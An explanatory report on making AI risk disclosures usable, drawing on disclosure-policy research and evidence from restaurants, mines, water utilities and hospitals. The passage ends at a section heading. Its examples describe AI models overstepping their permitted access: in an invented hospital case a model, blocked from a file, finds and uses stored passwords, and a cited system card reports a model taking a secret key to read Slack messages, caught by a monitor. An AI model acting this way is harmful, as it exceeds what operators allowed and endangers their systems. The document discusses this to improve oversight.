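# Getting AI Risk Information to People Who Can Interpret It and Act on It

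## What disclosure is and when it becomes usable

Disclosure means making information available to someone outside the organisation that holds it, whether or not anyone uses it. In artificial intelligence, the holders are mostly developers, the companies that train AI models and learn from their own tests how those models can fail or do damage. Developers now publish a good deal of this information, and laws in California and the European Union require them to publish some of it and file more with governments. Possible readers include regulators, researchers, journalists, insurers and operators, the organisations that run an AI system in their own work or product.

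A document can be public for months without reaching anyone who could act on it. In an invented example, a developer releases a model with a system card, a public document on the model's capabilities, test results and safeguards. According to page 140, in 3% of test runs the model, blocked from a file it needed, searched the machine for stored passwords and used one. A hospital group gives the model access to its billing system. The group's security manager could clear the stored passwords off the machine the model uses there in an afternoon, but she never opens the card, and in the sixth week the model finds an administrator's password. One paragraph sent to her before the rollout, describing the behaviour and the remedy, would probably have been enough for her to prevent this.

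Usable transparency is disclosure that reaches an identified reader in time to inform a decision they can make, in a form they can understand and check. Each part of this definition comes from a long debate over whether mandatory disclosure works at all.

### The action cycle

The fullest account of how disclosure leads to action comes from Fung, Graham and Weil, in *Full Disclosure*, a 2007 book in which a political scientist, a lawyer and an economist compared eighteen disclosure policies. Their subject is targeted transparency: policies that compel disclosure of specific facts in a set form in order to reduce a specific risk. Food labels and company accounts are examples. A freedom-of-information law is not, because it opens government files in general and aims at no particular risk. They describe the working of a targeted policy as an action cycle:

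1. A government compels an organisation, the discloser, to release facts that it would otherwise keep back or release selectively.
2. Users such as customers, investors, workers or residents notice the facts, understand them and weigh them.
3. Some users then act differently. They buy another product, sell their shares or complain.
4. The discloser notices the change and works out what caused it.
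5. The discloser alters its product or its conduct, and the next round of disclosure reports the result.

The cycle can change behaviour without doing any good. Fung and colleagues count any change in behaviour as an effect of a policy, but they call the policy effective only if the changes advance its aim. The US Congress ordered nutrition labels in 1990 to reduce heart disease, cancer and other chronic illness. The labels have no effect if shoppers ignore them, and they have an effect without being effective if shoppers switch to biscuits with less sugar but more saturated fat. Similarly, an AI developer could respond to bad press about one test by training its next model to pass that test, without making the model any safer.

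Their central condition is that new information must become embedded in decisions people already make. Users take up information when it serves a goal they already have, fits the time, place and format of their usual choices, and is something they can understand. Los Angeles County's restaurant grades meet these conditions well. An inspector reduces a long checklist to an A, B or C, and diners see the letter at the door while they are deciding whether to go in. Disclosers must also embed users' reactions in their own decisions, which requires noticing the reaction, reading its cause correctly and having some way to respond. A car maker that learns of falling sales for models with poor rollover ratings may still need three or four years to redesign them.

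The reader need not be the person at risk. Few US borrowers looked up figures on mortgage lending by race and income, but community groups and bank regulators did, and they used the figures to press banks. Intermediaries like these interpret disclosures for others, but Weil, Graham and Fung (2013) warn in *Targeting Transparency* that their agendas may differ from those of the people they speak for. The paper also notes that disclosers sometimes act before the press or the public reacts, as when some chemical companies cut toxic pollution once they knew they would have to publish the figures. The expectation that someone will read the figures seems to be part of the reason, though presumably only while the discloser believes such a reader exists.

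### The case that mandated disclosure fails

In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, the legal scholars Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) think disclosure rarely completes the cycle. They found several hundred disclosure statutes in California, Michigan and Illinois alone, surveyed the empirical literature on loans, medical consent, contract terms and other fields, and concluded that mandated disclosure chronically fails to achieve its purpose. Where it appears to succeed, they think it generally takes more money, effort and time than the benefits justify.

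Ben-Shahar and Schneider also argue that mandated disclosure inherently fails, because it rests on false assumptions about how people think and about the decisions it is supposed to improve, and because it needs an "impossibly long series of unlikely achievements". The lawmaker has to pick a problem that disclosure can solve, decide how much to require and put the standard into words. The discloser has to interpret the mandate, assemble the data and deliver it without obstruction. The reader has to acquire the information, understand it, analyse it and choose. *More Than You Wanted to Know* (Ben-Shahar, 2014) concludes that disclosure does not work and "cannot be fixed". The policy harm he and Schneider fear most is that disclosure will displace other responses, since a legislature that has ordered it may feel it has dealt with the problem. *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar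 and Schneider, 2015) therefore urges policymakers to ask which problems need regulation and what kind of response would help.

The two camps agree that more information is not better in itself, and that disclosure succeeds only through a long chain of events. *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) calls this chain "exceedingly complex". Both camps accept that a disclosure can mislead people or waste money, and both want lawmakers to fit the tool to the problem. Fung and colleagues give the example of leaded petrol, which Congress banned rather than labelled because labels would have left some children breathing more lead than others.

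Fung and colleagues disagree with Ben-Shahar and Schneider about whether good design can make disclosure work often enough to justify it. The evidence in *Full Disclosure* is less favourable than its reputation suggests. Fung and colleagues examined eight US policies and judged three highly effective, three moderately effective and two ineffective. A 2019 reanalysis has since challenged one of the three best results, the restaurant grades. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's standard example is a lay person facing an unfamiliar choice with a standard form in hand, such as a borrower, a patient, an online shopper or a suspect under questioning. They say explicitly that they are not claiming information never helps anyone decide. Much AI safety information goes, or could go, to professionals who make the same kind of decision repeatedly, so the critique probably applies most to documents for the general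 public and less to reports for regulators. It still applies to regulators somewhat, because an official with three hundred reports and two colleagues is also short of attention.

### Five tests

Taken together, the two accounts suggest five things to ask of any disclosure.

1. Does the information reach a named reader? The discloser should be able to say which person or post is meant to read it: the hospital's security manager, for instance, rather than "stakeholders".
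2. Does it arrive in time? US employers must give sixty days' notice of a plant closure, but by then they have already decided, and Fung and colleagues rated the rule ineffective.
3. Can the reader understand it? Workers in one study they cite grasped only about 60% of what chemical safety sheets told them.
4. Can the reader, or someone the reader trusts, check it? The theory of embedding starts from the assumption that the information is accurate. Disclosers have every reason to soften bad news, so an AI regulator cannot start there.
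5. Does it bear on a decision the reader can take? Chemical labels did little for workers who could neither change jobs nor persuade a manager to change the chemical.

These five tests cover the reader's side of the action cycle. A disclosure that passes all of them is usable. Whether the developer then changes its conduct must be measured separately.

Disclosure has to pass all five tests, so the overall chance of success can be low even when it is likely to pass each one. If the tests are independent and each has a 70% chance of being passed, the chance of passing all five is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. The figures below are illustrative.

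| Strength of the five links | Chance that all five hold |
|---|---|
| All at 70% | 17% |
| All at 87% | 50% |
| Four at 95%, one at 10% | 8% |
| The same, with the weak link raised to 50% | 41% |
| The same, with the weak link left at 10% and the other four made perfect | 10% |

The last two rows show that disclosure can be no more effective than its weakest step, so a developer gains almost nothing by improving the prose of a report that nobody receives.

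The 17% figure assumes that the links are independent, which is a simplification. A developer careful enough to choose a reader will often be careful about timing too, and when links tend to succeed or fail together, the chain is more likely to hold. In the extreme case, where five links of 70% always hold or fail together, the chain holds 70% of the time. Strengthening one link can also weaken another. A report written within a day is harder to verify, and a letter grade that anyone can understand leaves out the detail a checker needs. If the failures rarely coincide, the chain's chance of holding can fall well below 17%.

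### Three fallacies in AI data transparency

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies this line of research to laws that require AI developers to disclose information about their training data. Its main cases are the EU AI Act and California's AB 2013, a 2024 law that makes developers of generative AI post summaries of their datasets. The paper identifies three recurring mistakes, which it calls gaps.

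The specification gap is the difference between a law's goal and the facts it requires developers to disclose. Shen and colleagues rank disclosures from shallowest to deepest: written descriptions of a dataset, "membership access" (a yes-or-no answer on whether the data include a given document), samples, and the full data. They match each goal to the shallowest disclosure that would serve it. A novelist who wants to know whether a developer trained on her book needs membership access. AB 2013 entitles her to a statement on whether the datasets contain any copyrighted material, which is too vague to help her. Even someone who had read all the data could not tell from it whether the finished model was biased, because a developer can correct for a skewed dataset during training.

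The enforcement gap is the gap between the legal duty to disclose and the means of making companies do so truthfully. Campaigners often ask for "nutrition labels" for AI, so Shen and colleagues look at how well food labelling rules were enforced. In random samples in 1994, the US Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. Regulators later stopped random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 the FDA secured two court injunctions for misleading labels. AB 2013 names no enforcing agency. The consumer law that would probably apply carries penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, while an honest disclosure could expose the developer to a much more serious copyright claim, so it may be rational for developers to stay silent. Outsiders also can't easily catch a false statement by questioning the model, because a model can memorise a text without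 reproducing it and can produce passages word for word that were not in its training data.

The impact gap remains even when a law requires the right facts and companies report them truthfully. Readers may face too much material, as with US home loans, which involve about fifty disclosure forms. They may also have no alternative to switch to, since most developers train on as much of the internet as they can collect. And companies may comply without providing useful information. After the United States required sesame to be declared as an allergen, more foods listed it as an ingredient, because over-reporting carried little risk of a penalty. A developer could similarly list thousands of data sources in no useful order.

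Most of this fits the five tests. A specification gap means that the information is irrelevant to the reader's decision. An enforcement gap means that nobody can check the information, or that the developer never released it, so it reaches no reader. The impact gap covers readers who cannot understand a disclosure and readers who understand it but have no alternative to choose. It also includes evasive companies, but they belong to the discloser's side of the action cycle, which the tests do not cover. None of the gaps concerns lateness. That is reasonable for a dataset summary, which loses little of its usefulness in two months, but an incident report that late may be worthless. The paper is a conceptual analysis of training data and does not measure how anyone reads these summaries, so its lessons apply to reports of dangerous behaviour only by analogy.

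### The main AI documents

Most AI risk information leaves AI companies in five kinds of document. Several of these concern frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Each law sets its own threshold for which developers qualify.

| Document | What it contains | Who writes it | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | One model's capabilities, test results and safeguards, usually at release | The developer | The public |
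| Frontier AI framework | How the company assesses and manages severe risks across its models | A frontier developer | The public |
| Transparency report | Facts that a law requires about a new model, such as its intended uses and restrictions | A frontier developer | The public |
| Confidential risk summary | The company's assessment of severe risks, including risks from models it uses only internally | A large frontier developer | A government office |
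| Incident report | What happened in a particular event, and when | Usually the developer | A government authority, often in confidence |

The boundaries between these documents are loose. California lets a developer put the contents of its transparency report inside a system card, and the public release reports that leading developers promised the White House in 2023 overlap with both. Those reports were to include safety evaluations, significant limitations and the results of adversarial testing, according to *Information Flow* (2024), part of a report on AI accountability by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). A reader often needs both the framework, which states what level of danger would oblige the company to act, and the system card, which gives the test results to compare with that level.

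Public documents, like the hospital's system card, tend not to be written for a particular reader. The confidential ones are written for an authority, but researchers and journalists cannot see them, so the authority must do all the checking.

### Push and pull

NTIA also distinguishes between pushing and pulling information. Developers push information when they publish or send it, whether by choice or under a legal duty. Other people pull it when they obtain it themselves, for instance by testing the system, within limits that protect intellectual property, privacy and security. All five documents in the table are examples of push. An authority pulls information when it demands records or examines a model. For example, the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request documents from providers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models.

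With push disclosure, the company with the most to lose from the information chooses the wording and often the facts. The information also goes out of date as developers change their systems, so NTIA wants them to keep their documents current and wants outsiders to have continued access where necessary. Pull disclosure does better on several of the tests because the reader is known, the question comes from a decision that reader has to make, and direct access lets them check the answer. But it requires more of the reader, who needs the staff and skill to ask a precise question and understand the answer.

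Operators and affected organisations (third parties whose systems or people an AI system has acted on) also have information to disclose, because developers do not hold all the relevant facts. NTIA gives the example of a company that makes an image generator and needs others to tell it how people have adapted the generator and what harm has followed.

NTIA recommends a mixture of push and pull, part compulsory and part voluntary. One reason to want both is that an authority can ask only about what it suspects. If no developer has ever reported that a model searched for passwords, no official will think to request the logs that show it. A short compulsory notice may therefore have to come before the detailed request.

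## Deciding whether disclosure can do the job: evidence from other regulated sectors

A lawmaker who can order such a notice still has to decide whether disclosure suits the risk. Weil and colleagues advise looking for another tool when nobody agrees on how to measure the risk, nobody can explain it clearly, or the agency in charge lacks the capacity to run the scheme. They think a standard may work better if the government wants one specific outcome, such as a particular safety practice. AI regulators have little experience of their own to draw on, but restaurants, mines, water utilities, food makers and hospitals have had to disclose safety information for years, and researchers have measured the results.

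Most of this research has trouble separating the effect of a disclosure rule from other causes. Governments tend to introduce these rules after something has gone wrong, so other things change at the same time, and harm often falls after a bad year anyway. Researchers therefore compare the places or companies under the rule with others outside it. This comparison works only if both groups would have changed in the same way without the rule, and the best-known result in the field failed because that condition wasn't met.

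### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. The county supervisors voted for hygiene grades a month later, and the rule took effect on 16 January 1998. Inspectors, who already scored every restaurant out of 100, began issuing a card for the window with an A for 90 or more, a B for the 80s and a C for the 70s. Each city in the county could decide whether to make display compulsory, and by the end of 1998 about 80% of restaurants were in cities that had.

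Jin and Leslie's 2003 study, *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, examined three steps between card and health. It used every inspection result in the county from 1996 to 1998, sales-tax records showing quarterly revenue for 13,544 restaurants, and hospital admissions for all of California from 1995 to 1999.

| Outcome | What they compared | Estimated effect of compulsory cards |
|---|---|---|
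| Inspection scores | The same restaurants before and after the cards | Up 4.4 points, or 5.3% |
| Revenue of A-grade restaurants | Restaurants with cards and restaurants still waiting for an inspection | Up 5.7% |
| Revenue of B-grade restaurants | The same | Up 0.7% |
| Revenue of C-grade restaurants | The same | Down 1% |
| Hospital admissions for foodborne illness | Los Angeles and the rest of California, with other digestive disorders as a further check | Down 20% |

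The revenue result is good evidence that diners used the cards. Before 1998, customers could not easily see a restaurant's hygiene score, so its revenue did not change when the score did. Once restaurants had cards, an A was worth nearly $15,000 a year to an average restaurant. Inspectors visited at random times, so some restaurants had cards while similar ones did not, which gave Jin and Leslie a reasonable comparison group.

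The rise in scores is harder to interpret. Every restaurant inspected after the rule took effect received a card, so there was no comparison group inspected without cards over the same period. The county also changed its scoring criteria in July 1997 and March 1998, and Jin and Leslie had to separate those changes from the effect of the cards. In addition, the distribution of scores, which had been smooth, developed a sharp spike at exactly 90 after the cards were introduced. The most likely explanation is that inspectors overlooked a violation when a restaurant was a point or two short of an A.

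The hospital figures matter because lenient inspectors could not have reduced illness. In 1998, admissions for foodborne illness fell by 13.3% in Los Angeles and rose by 3.2% in the rest of California. After adjustment, Jin and Leslie estimated that compulsory grade cards reduced admissions by about 20%, and their standard error implies a 95% range of roughly 13% to 26%. They also argued that some kitchens must have become cleaner, because diners moving to cleaner restaurants could not explain the whole fall.

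Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) report in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* that nearly 30 jurisdictions, from New York to South Korea, adopted restaurant grades after the study came out. Officials or commentators cited the hospital result in 61% of the policy debates the researchers identified. Fung and colleagues also relied on it when they made the grades their model of good design.

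### Why the hospital result failed

Ho and colleagues initially accepted the 20% figure. While planning a randomised trial of restaurant grades in Seattle and the surrounding county, they found that hospital admissions for foodborne illness vary so much by chance that even a 20% effect would be hard to detect. Los Angeles had only 309 to 431 such admissions a year, so they wanted to know why the effect had looked so clear there. They collected hospital records for 1983 to 2009, reports of foodborne illness for 1990 to 2015 and salmonella cases back to 1964. They reproduced the original result using the original five years of data, but with more data they found that it depended on the choice of comparison group and on a term missing from the equation.

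Jin and Leslie's comparison group was unsuitable because it included northern California, which had not had the salmonella outbreak that struck the south of the state in the early 1990s. The outbreak was one of the biggest in California's history and was caused by contaminated eggs, apparently from a single large producer. Cases peaked around 1994, then fell as egg producers began testing and vaccinating their hens. Jin and Leslie's data started in 1995, after the peak, so they mistook the end of the outbreak for an effect of the restaurant cards.

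Orange County, next door to Los Angeles, had the same outbreak and never introduced restaurant grades.

| Salmonella cases per 100,000 people | Los Angeles | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998, when Los Angeles introduced grades | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Ho and colleagues then ran a placebo test, applying the original model to the other southern counties as though they had introduced grades in 1998. None had changed its grading policy in those years, so a sound method should have shown no effect. The model estimated a fall in foodborne admissions of about 24%, close to the 27% it estimated for Los Angeles on the same data.

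The missing term needs more explanation. Jin and Leslie used other digestive disorders, such as ulcers, to check for changes in hospital admissions that had nothing to do with food. The full version of this method has three steps:

1. Take the change in foodborne admissions in Los Angeles after January 1998 and subtract the change in the comparison region.
2. Do the same for other digestive disorders.
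3. Subtract the digestive figure from the foodborne figure. What remains is the estimated effect of grading.

Without the missing term, the equation treated foodborne admissions and other digestive admissions as following the same path in the comparison region. Foodborne admissions actually fell there, while the others rose. The equation replaced both changes with their average, which made the fall in foodborne illness there look much smaller than it was. The next table shows the effect of this error when the rest of southern California is the comparison region. Figures are changes in the natural logarithm of admissions, so −0.20 means a fall of about 18%.

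| Change after January 1998 | Original equation | Full equation |
|---|---|---|
| Foodborne, Los Angeles | −0.20 | −0.19 |
| Foodborne, comparison region | −0.05 | −0.19 |
| Other digestive, Los Angeles | +0.09 | +0.08 |
| Other digestive, comparison region | −0.05 | +0.09 |
| Estimated effect of grading | −0.28 | +0.02 |

The columns do not add up exactly because of rounding. The omission also made the estimates look more precise than they were. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, the original equation showed an effect where none existed 22% of the time with the shortest run of data and up to 51% of the time with a longer one, compared with the 5% that the usual threshold allows.

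The estimated effect of compulsory grades falls to zero only when both corrections are made. Correcting the equation but still using the rest of California as the comparison leaves an apparent cut in admissions of about 18%. Switching the comparison to southern California but keeping the old equation leaves an apparent cut of 27%. Ho and colleagues reached a similar result with the whole state as the comparison by adding campylobacter, the other leading cause of foodborne illness, which made salmonella count for less. With the corrected equation, the effect then shrank to about 10% and was no longer statistically significant.

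Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply with the same title, found that the decline still stood out compared with central and northern California but was insignificant compared with the rest of the south. They suggested that the Los Angeles rule might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties as well. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) dispute this in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*. Inspectors needed months to visit more than 20,000 establishments, so any benefit should have appeared first in Los Angeles and spread gradually. The original model instead shows the same effect across the whole south within the first quarter of 1998. The decline also started in 1994, more than three years before the first card. And if grades in one county improved hygiene in ten, the neighbouring counties were not a valid comparison for the original study.

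The egg outbreak is the much more likely explanation. Jin and Leslie agree with the other side that results from the fuller equation are more trustworthy, and that media attention and political pressure in Los Angeles make it hard to isolate the effect of the cards.

The reanalysis does not rule out that the grades improved health. Its estimate for compulsory grades, with southern California as the comparison, has a standard error of 0.10, which is consistent with anything from an 18% fall in admissions to a 22% rise. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the revenue and inspection results, so those are unaffected. In Fung and colleagues' terms, the grades probably had an effect, since diners changed where they spent their money, but nobody has shown that they were effective at preventing illness.

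### Known facts in a more visible place

Later work on restaurants suggests that the placement of information matters even when its content stays the same. *Digitizing Disclosure* (Dai and Luca, 2020) examines the posting of San Francisco's hygiene scores on Yelp, where people read reviews before choosing a restaurant. An earlier conference abstract of the study reports that posting the scores cut purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to higher-scoring ones. A prominent warning, shown only for restaurants with poor scores, cut them by a further 9%. Restaurants that received a warning were also less likely to receive another. The abstract reports purchase intentions rather than sales and gives no margin of error, but the two-stage design separates the effect of publishing a score from the effect of drawing attention to it.

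A US rule on mine safety provides a cleaner test with professional readers. The Dodd-Frank financial reform act of 2010 required companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission to include their mine-safety records in their financial reports. The records were already public elsewhere, so the rule changed only where people could find them. Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2016) compared mines whose owners had to report with mines whose owners did not. After the rule took effect, the reporting companies' mines had fewer safety citations and injuries than the others, and their labour productivity also fell.

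The fall in productivity makes the safety result more believable, because it suggests that the mines spent time and effort on safety. Mines report their own injuries and could have underreported them, but government inspectors issue the citations. Stock prices and mutual fund holdings also reacted, so Christensen and colleagues concluded that greater awareness was the likely mechanism. Investors who would never have searched a mine-safety database saw the record in a document they already read. The comparison is again the weak point, because companies with listed securities differ from private ones in size and exposure to publicity. Something else that affected only listed companies at that time could have produced part of the result.

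AI developers publish many of their test results in system cards, much as mine-safety records were already available in a public database. The mining study suggests that repeating these results in documents that buyers or investors use could change developers' behaviour without any new testing.

The evidence from water utilities is similar, though the audience is different. In 1996 Congress required US drinking-water suppliers to send their customers a yearly report on contaminants and any violations of federal rules. Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, followed 517 water systems in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. Larger utilities, which had to mail the report directly to customers, cut total violations by 30% to 44% and severe health violations by 40% to 57%.

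Households usually cannot change their water company, so fear of losing customers can hardly explain why the utilities acted. They seem to have acted because their managers expected complaints, political trouble or embarrassment once every household received a list of violations. Weil and colleagues group the utilities with the chemical companies that cut pollution before anyone had reacted. This matters for AI because many people exposed to an AI system did not choose it and cannot opt out.

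The size of the effect is uncertain for two reasons. Utilities do much of their own sampling, so a fall in recorded violations could partly reflect a change in how they tested or reported. The estimate also comes from one state. Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2023) note this and extend the analysis to violations across the country. The Massachusetts range is better evidence that mailed reports changed utilities' conduct than of how much they would change it elsewhere.

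### Publicity that warns other companies

In the mining and water cases, the company that disclosed was the one that changed, but publicity can also affect companies that read about another company. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, studied press releases from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which inspects workplaces and fines employers for safety violations. From 2009, the agency generally issued a press release when the penalty exceeded a set amount. Employers just below the cutoff had committed almost the same violations as employers just above it, but received no press release. Johnson could therefore compare what happened afterwards at other workplaces in the same area and industry as each group.

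Workplaces near a publicised offender complied better with safety law and had fewer injuries than workplaces near an unpublicised one. Johnson estimates that the agency would have needed many extra inspections to match the effect of one press release. The penalty cutoff for publicity makes this design stronger than a simple before-and-after comparison, since it is hard to think of another reason why nearby compliance would jump at that penalty. The publicity probably works by deterrence. Local managers learn that inspectors are active, that violations are expensive, and that workers and customers will hear about them.

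Unlike a system card, such a press release reported facts that a government inspector had already established, and the violations carried a penalty. An AI regulator could publish confirmed violations in the same way, but only if it had the power and staff to investigate. There are also far fewer frontier developers than factories, and they probably hear of one another's troubles already, so a press release may add less to what they know.

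### Whether customers or producers respond

There is modest evidence that consumer disclosure helps people choose, which is how lawmakers usually justify it. Ho and colleagues cite a study of US nursing homes in which report cards led patients to pick higher-rated homes, though the effect was described as minimal. They also cite a study of school grades, which affected house prices at first but lost influence as people stopped paying attention to grades that changed from year to year partly by chance.

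Food labels can change what manufacturers sell as well as what consumers eat. *A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors and Industry Practices* (Shangguan et al., 2019) pooled studies of labelling. Consumers who saw labels took in somewhat less energy and fat and ate somewhat more vegetables, while several other parts of their diet showed no clear change. Manufacturers reduced the salt in their products and cut artificial trans fat by a much larger proportion than consumers changed any part of their diet. Removing trans fat from a product protects everyone who buys it, including people who don't read the label.

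The result for manufacturers is uncertain because the pooled analysis included fewer studies of industry than of consumers, and because medical research, city bans and lawsuits were also putting pressure on trans fat while labels were being introduced. Manufacturers had a substitute ready, too. They did not reformulate across the board, and the analysis found no clear change in calories or saturated fat. This pattern is consistent with labels prompting changes that are cheap for the producer, easy to state on a label and embarrassing not to make.

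A frontier developer is in a similar position when a disclosure concerns a specific safeguard, such as limits on a model's access to stored passwords. The developer can add the safeguard once and protect all its customers. A disclosure about a risk that nobody yet knows how to remove is more like a label on saturated fat, because the developer may be able to do little about the risk without making the product less attractive.

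### Hospital reports

Hospitals are the closest comparison to AI developers in some respects. Their work is technical, outcomes depend partly on the difficulty of the case, and most patients cannot judge the quality of their care. Researchers have also run experiments on hospital reports, which they have rarely been able to do in other sectors.

*Does Publicizing Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?* (Hibbard et al., 2003) compared Wisconsin hospitals whose results were published, hospitals that received their results privately, and hospitals that received no report. The hospitals in the public report took up more quality-improvement work than the others, particularly in areas where they had scored badly. This suggests that publicity had an effect beyond that of the information alone. However, only the private-report and no-report groups were randomly assigned; the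 public group consisted of hospitals in one part of the state. The study also relied on hospitals' own accounts of their improvement work, and hospitals that had received bad publicity had good reason to report theirs more fully.

Two years later, the same researchers found better obstetric results at the hospitals whose performance had been made public, but no significant movement of patients between hospitals. Managers seem to have acted to protect their hospitals' reputations rather than their market share, much as the water utilities did.

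A randomised trial in Ontario had less encouraging results. Tu and colleagues (2009), in *Effectiveness of Public Report Cards for Improving the Quality of Cardiac Care*, randomly assigned hospitals to have their report cards on heart attack and heart failure care published early or late. Early publication did not significantly improve the trial's main measures, which were composite scores for whether patients received the recommended treatments. Deaths after heart attacks were somewhat lower in the early group, but the trial was not designed to test this, and the difference is hard to explain when the recommended treatments hardly changed.

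The Ontario trial is stronger evidence on whether public reports improve care, because the order in which hospitals' report cards were published was random. Its results do not quite contradict the Wisconsin study, since the Wisconsin researchers counted projects, while the Ontario researchers measured what happened to patients. A hospital can start many projects without changing treatment much. The late group in Ontario also knew that its own report cards were coming. If hospitals act when they expect publication, as the water utilities apparently did, both groups may have improved, and the difference between them would understate the effect.

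### Selection and gaming

Publishing a score can also make things worse. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove and colleagues, 2003) studied report cards in New York and Pennsylvania that listed hospitals' and surgeons' death rates for heart bypass surgery. It compared elderly heart patients in those states with similar patients elsewhere. After the cards appeared, surgeons operated on healthier patients than before, and outcomes for sicker patients got worse. Ho and colleagues summarize the study as finding that the cards reduced social welfare because hospitals selected their patients.

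A hypothetical example shows how strong the incentive to turn away high-risk patients can be. A surgeon operates on 100 people a year. Ninety are low-risk patients with a 1% chance of dying, and ten are high-risk patients with a 10% chance. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 + 1.0 = 1.9, a rate of 1.9%. If the surgeon turns away the ten high-risk patients, the expected death rate falls by almost half, to 1.0%, without the surgeon operating any better. Those ten patients lose an operation that might have been their best chance.

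The usual remedy is risk adjustment, which compares each surgeon's results with those expected for similar patients. New York and Pennsylvania both used it. But it works only to the extent that the records capture how ill a patient is, and surgeons can see more than the records show. They can therefore still improve their scores by avoiding patients who look sicker than their records suggest.

Weil and colleagues describe a related problem in hospitals that have to disclose some aspects of patient safety but not others. These hospitals may shift effort to the reported risks while the unreported ones grow. The people who produce a score can also distort it. In Los Angeles, inspectors rather than restaurants caused the spike at 90. Ho and colleagues cite earlier work on New York's restaurant grades, which found that inspectors' scores varied too much to be reliable and that grading distorted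 how the city used its enforcement resources.

AI developers have equivalent options. A developer that publishes the share of test runs in which its model behaved dangerously can train the model for a particular test, choose easier tests, or stop testing in areas where the model does badly. It usually chooses both the test and the conditions, which gives it more control than any surgeon had. Its selection also leaves less evidence, because a refused patient appears in another hospital's records, while a test that nobody ran leaves no record. Rules that specify the test and require developers to report every result would remove some of these options, but a developer could still prepare its model for a test it knew in advance.

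### A checklist, and how frontier AI measures up

The studies differ too much to provide a formula for predicting when disclosure will work, but the successful cases share several conditions, and some of the failures lacked one of them.

| Condition | Evidence from other sectors | Does frontier AI meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Measures are comparable between companies | One checklist covered every Los Angeles restaurant. Erratic school grades lost their influence. | Mostly not. Developers run different tests under different conditions. |
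| The reader makes the same kind of choice repeatedly | Diners and investors choose often. Patients needing heart surgery usually choose once. | Yes for operators, who can reconsider at each release or contract renewal. Rarely for the general public. |
| The harm is identifiable | Mine injuries and water violations have a date, a place and a responsible company. | Sometimes. An operator may trace a break-in to a model, but a small chance of a catastrophe has no victims to count. |
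| There are rivals to switch to | Diners could walk to an A-grade restaurant. Water customers had no alternative, yet violations fell. | Partly. Operators have a few developers to choose from. Affected organisations have no contract to cancel. |
| The discloser expects somebody to react | Mining companies faced investors, and water utilities faced a report in every home. | Probably, for prominent findings. Less so for details deep in a system card. |
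| The discloser has an affordable remedy | Food makers could replace trans fat. | Yes for many specific safeguards. Not yet for risks that nobody knows how to remove. |
| The score is hard to improve without reducing the risk | Surgeons could turn away sick patients, and inspectors could round up an 89. | Doubtful while developers choose their own tests. |

Of these conditions, comparable measures and a score that is hard to game seem more necessary than competition. Disclosure can change conduct even without rivals, as it did among the water utilities, provided that managers worry about some other reaction. But if measures aren't comparable or the score is easy to game, a reader can respond sensibly to the published figure and still reward the wrong company. Regulators can address both problems by specifying the tests, but they can do little about the number of frontier developers.

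Disclosure rules are also harder to evaluate when harm is hard to identify. Los Angeles had more than 300 hospital admissions a year, a clear start date and a neighbouring county with the same eggs, yet researchers still took about 15 years to discover that the main health result was unsound. Severe AI incidents should be much rarer, and the same few companies release models worldwide, so there may be no unaffected place to use for comparison. A government that relies on harm statistics to judge an AI disclosure rule could therefore wait a very long time for an answer.

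For now, disclosure looks most promising where an operator has a remedy available, as the hospital's security manager did with her stored passwords. It looks weakest for risks to people who have no part in the decision. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, an accurate public score would not protect people who have never used it, and customers might have no reason to stop using it. That risk is closer to leaded petrol than to restaurant hygiene, and a binding standard on what developers may release would address it more directly.

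## Choosing the reader and writing for the decision that reader faces

A developer planning a disclosure should start with the person who will act on it. In the earlier hospital group example, the developer would start with the security manager and her machine, and only then look through the test results. The procedure has five steps.

1. Name the reader, as a person or a post. The security manager can change what is stored on the machine the model uses. The head of procurement, who signed the contract, can't.
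2. Name the decision. She has to decide what the model will be able to reach once the hospital connects it to the billing system.
3. Find the deadline. If the rollout is on a Monday and she needs an afternoon to clear the passwords, a notice sent on Friday evening is too late.
4. List the facts that would change the decision. For each candidate, ask whether she would do anything differently if it were false. She would if the model never used the passwords it found. She would not if the developer had run the test in March rather than April.
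5. Choose the form. Here a one-paragraph email will do, with a link to the full test for anyone who wants to check it.

The fourth step also shows how precise a fact has to be. Suppose that clearing the passwords costs the hospital £300 in staff time and removes the risk entirely, and that a break-in would cost £500,000. The work pays for itself if the chance of a break-in is above 300 ÷ 500,000, or 0.06%. For that decision, she needs to know that the behaviour is real and could happen on her machine, but whether the model did it in 3% of test runs or 12% makes little difference. If she is instead deciding whether to replace the model, at a cost of £100,000, the break-even chance rises to 20%. She then needs to know how the developer ran the test, how often her own staff's tasks would block the model, and whether a rival model does any better.

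The hospital is invented, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains a similar finding. OpenAI ran its new model and the older GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,218 tasks drawn from its own staff's coding work, and an automated monitor flagged suspicious actions. The monitor flagged GPT-6 Astra 34 times for more serious misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol 73 times. The card's overview reports this improvement, but a single sentence much further down reports that the new model was flagged more often for searching for credentials, such as passwords and access keys. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asked the model to investigate duplicate notifications, and the model took a service's secret key and used it to read Slack messages. A security manager with ten minutes to read the card would get more use from that sentence about credentials than from the overview.

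### Six readers and their decisions

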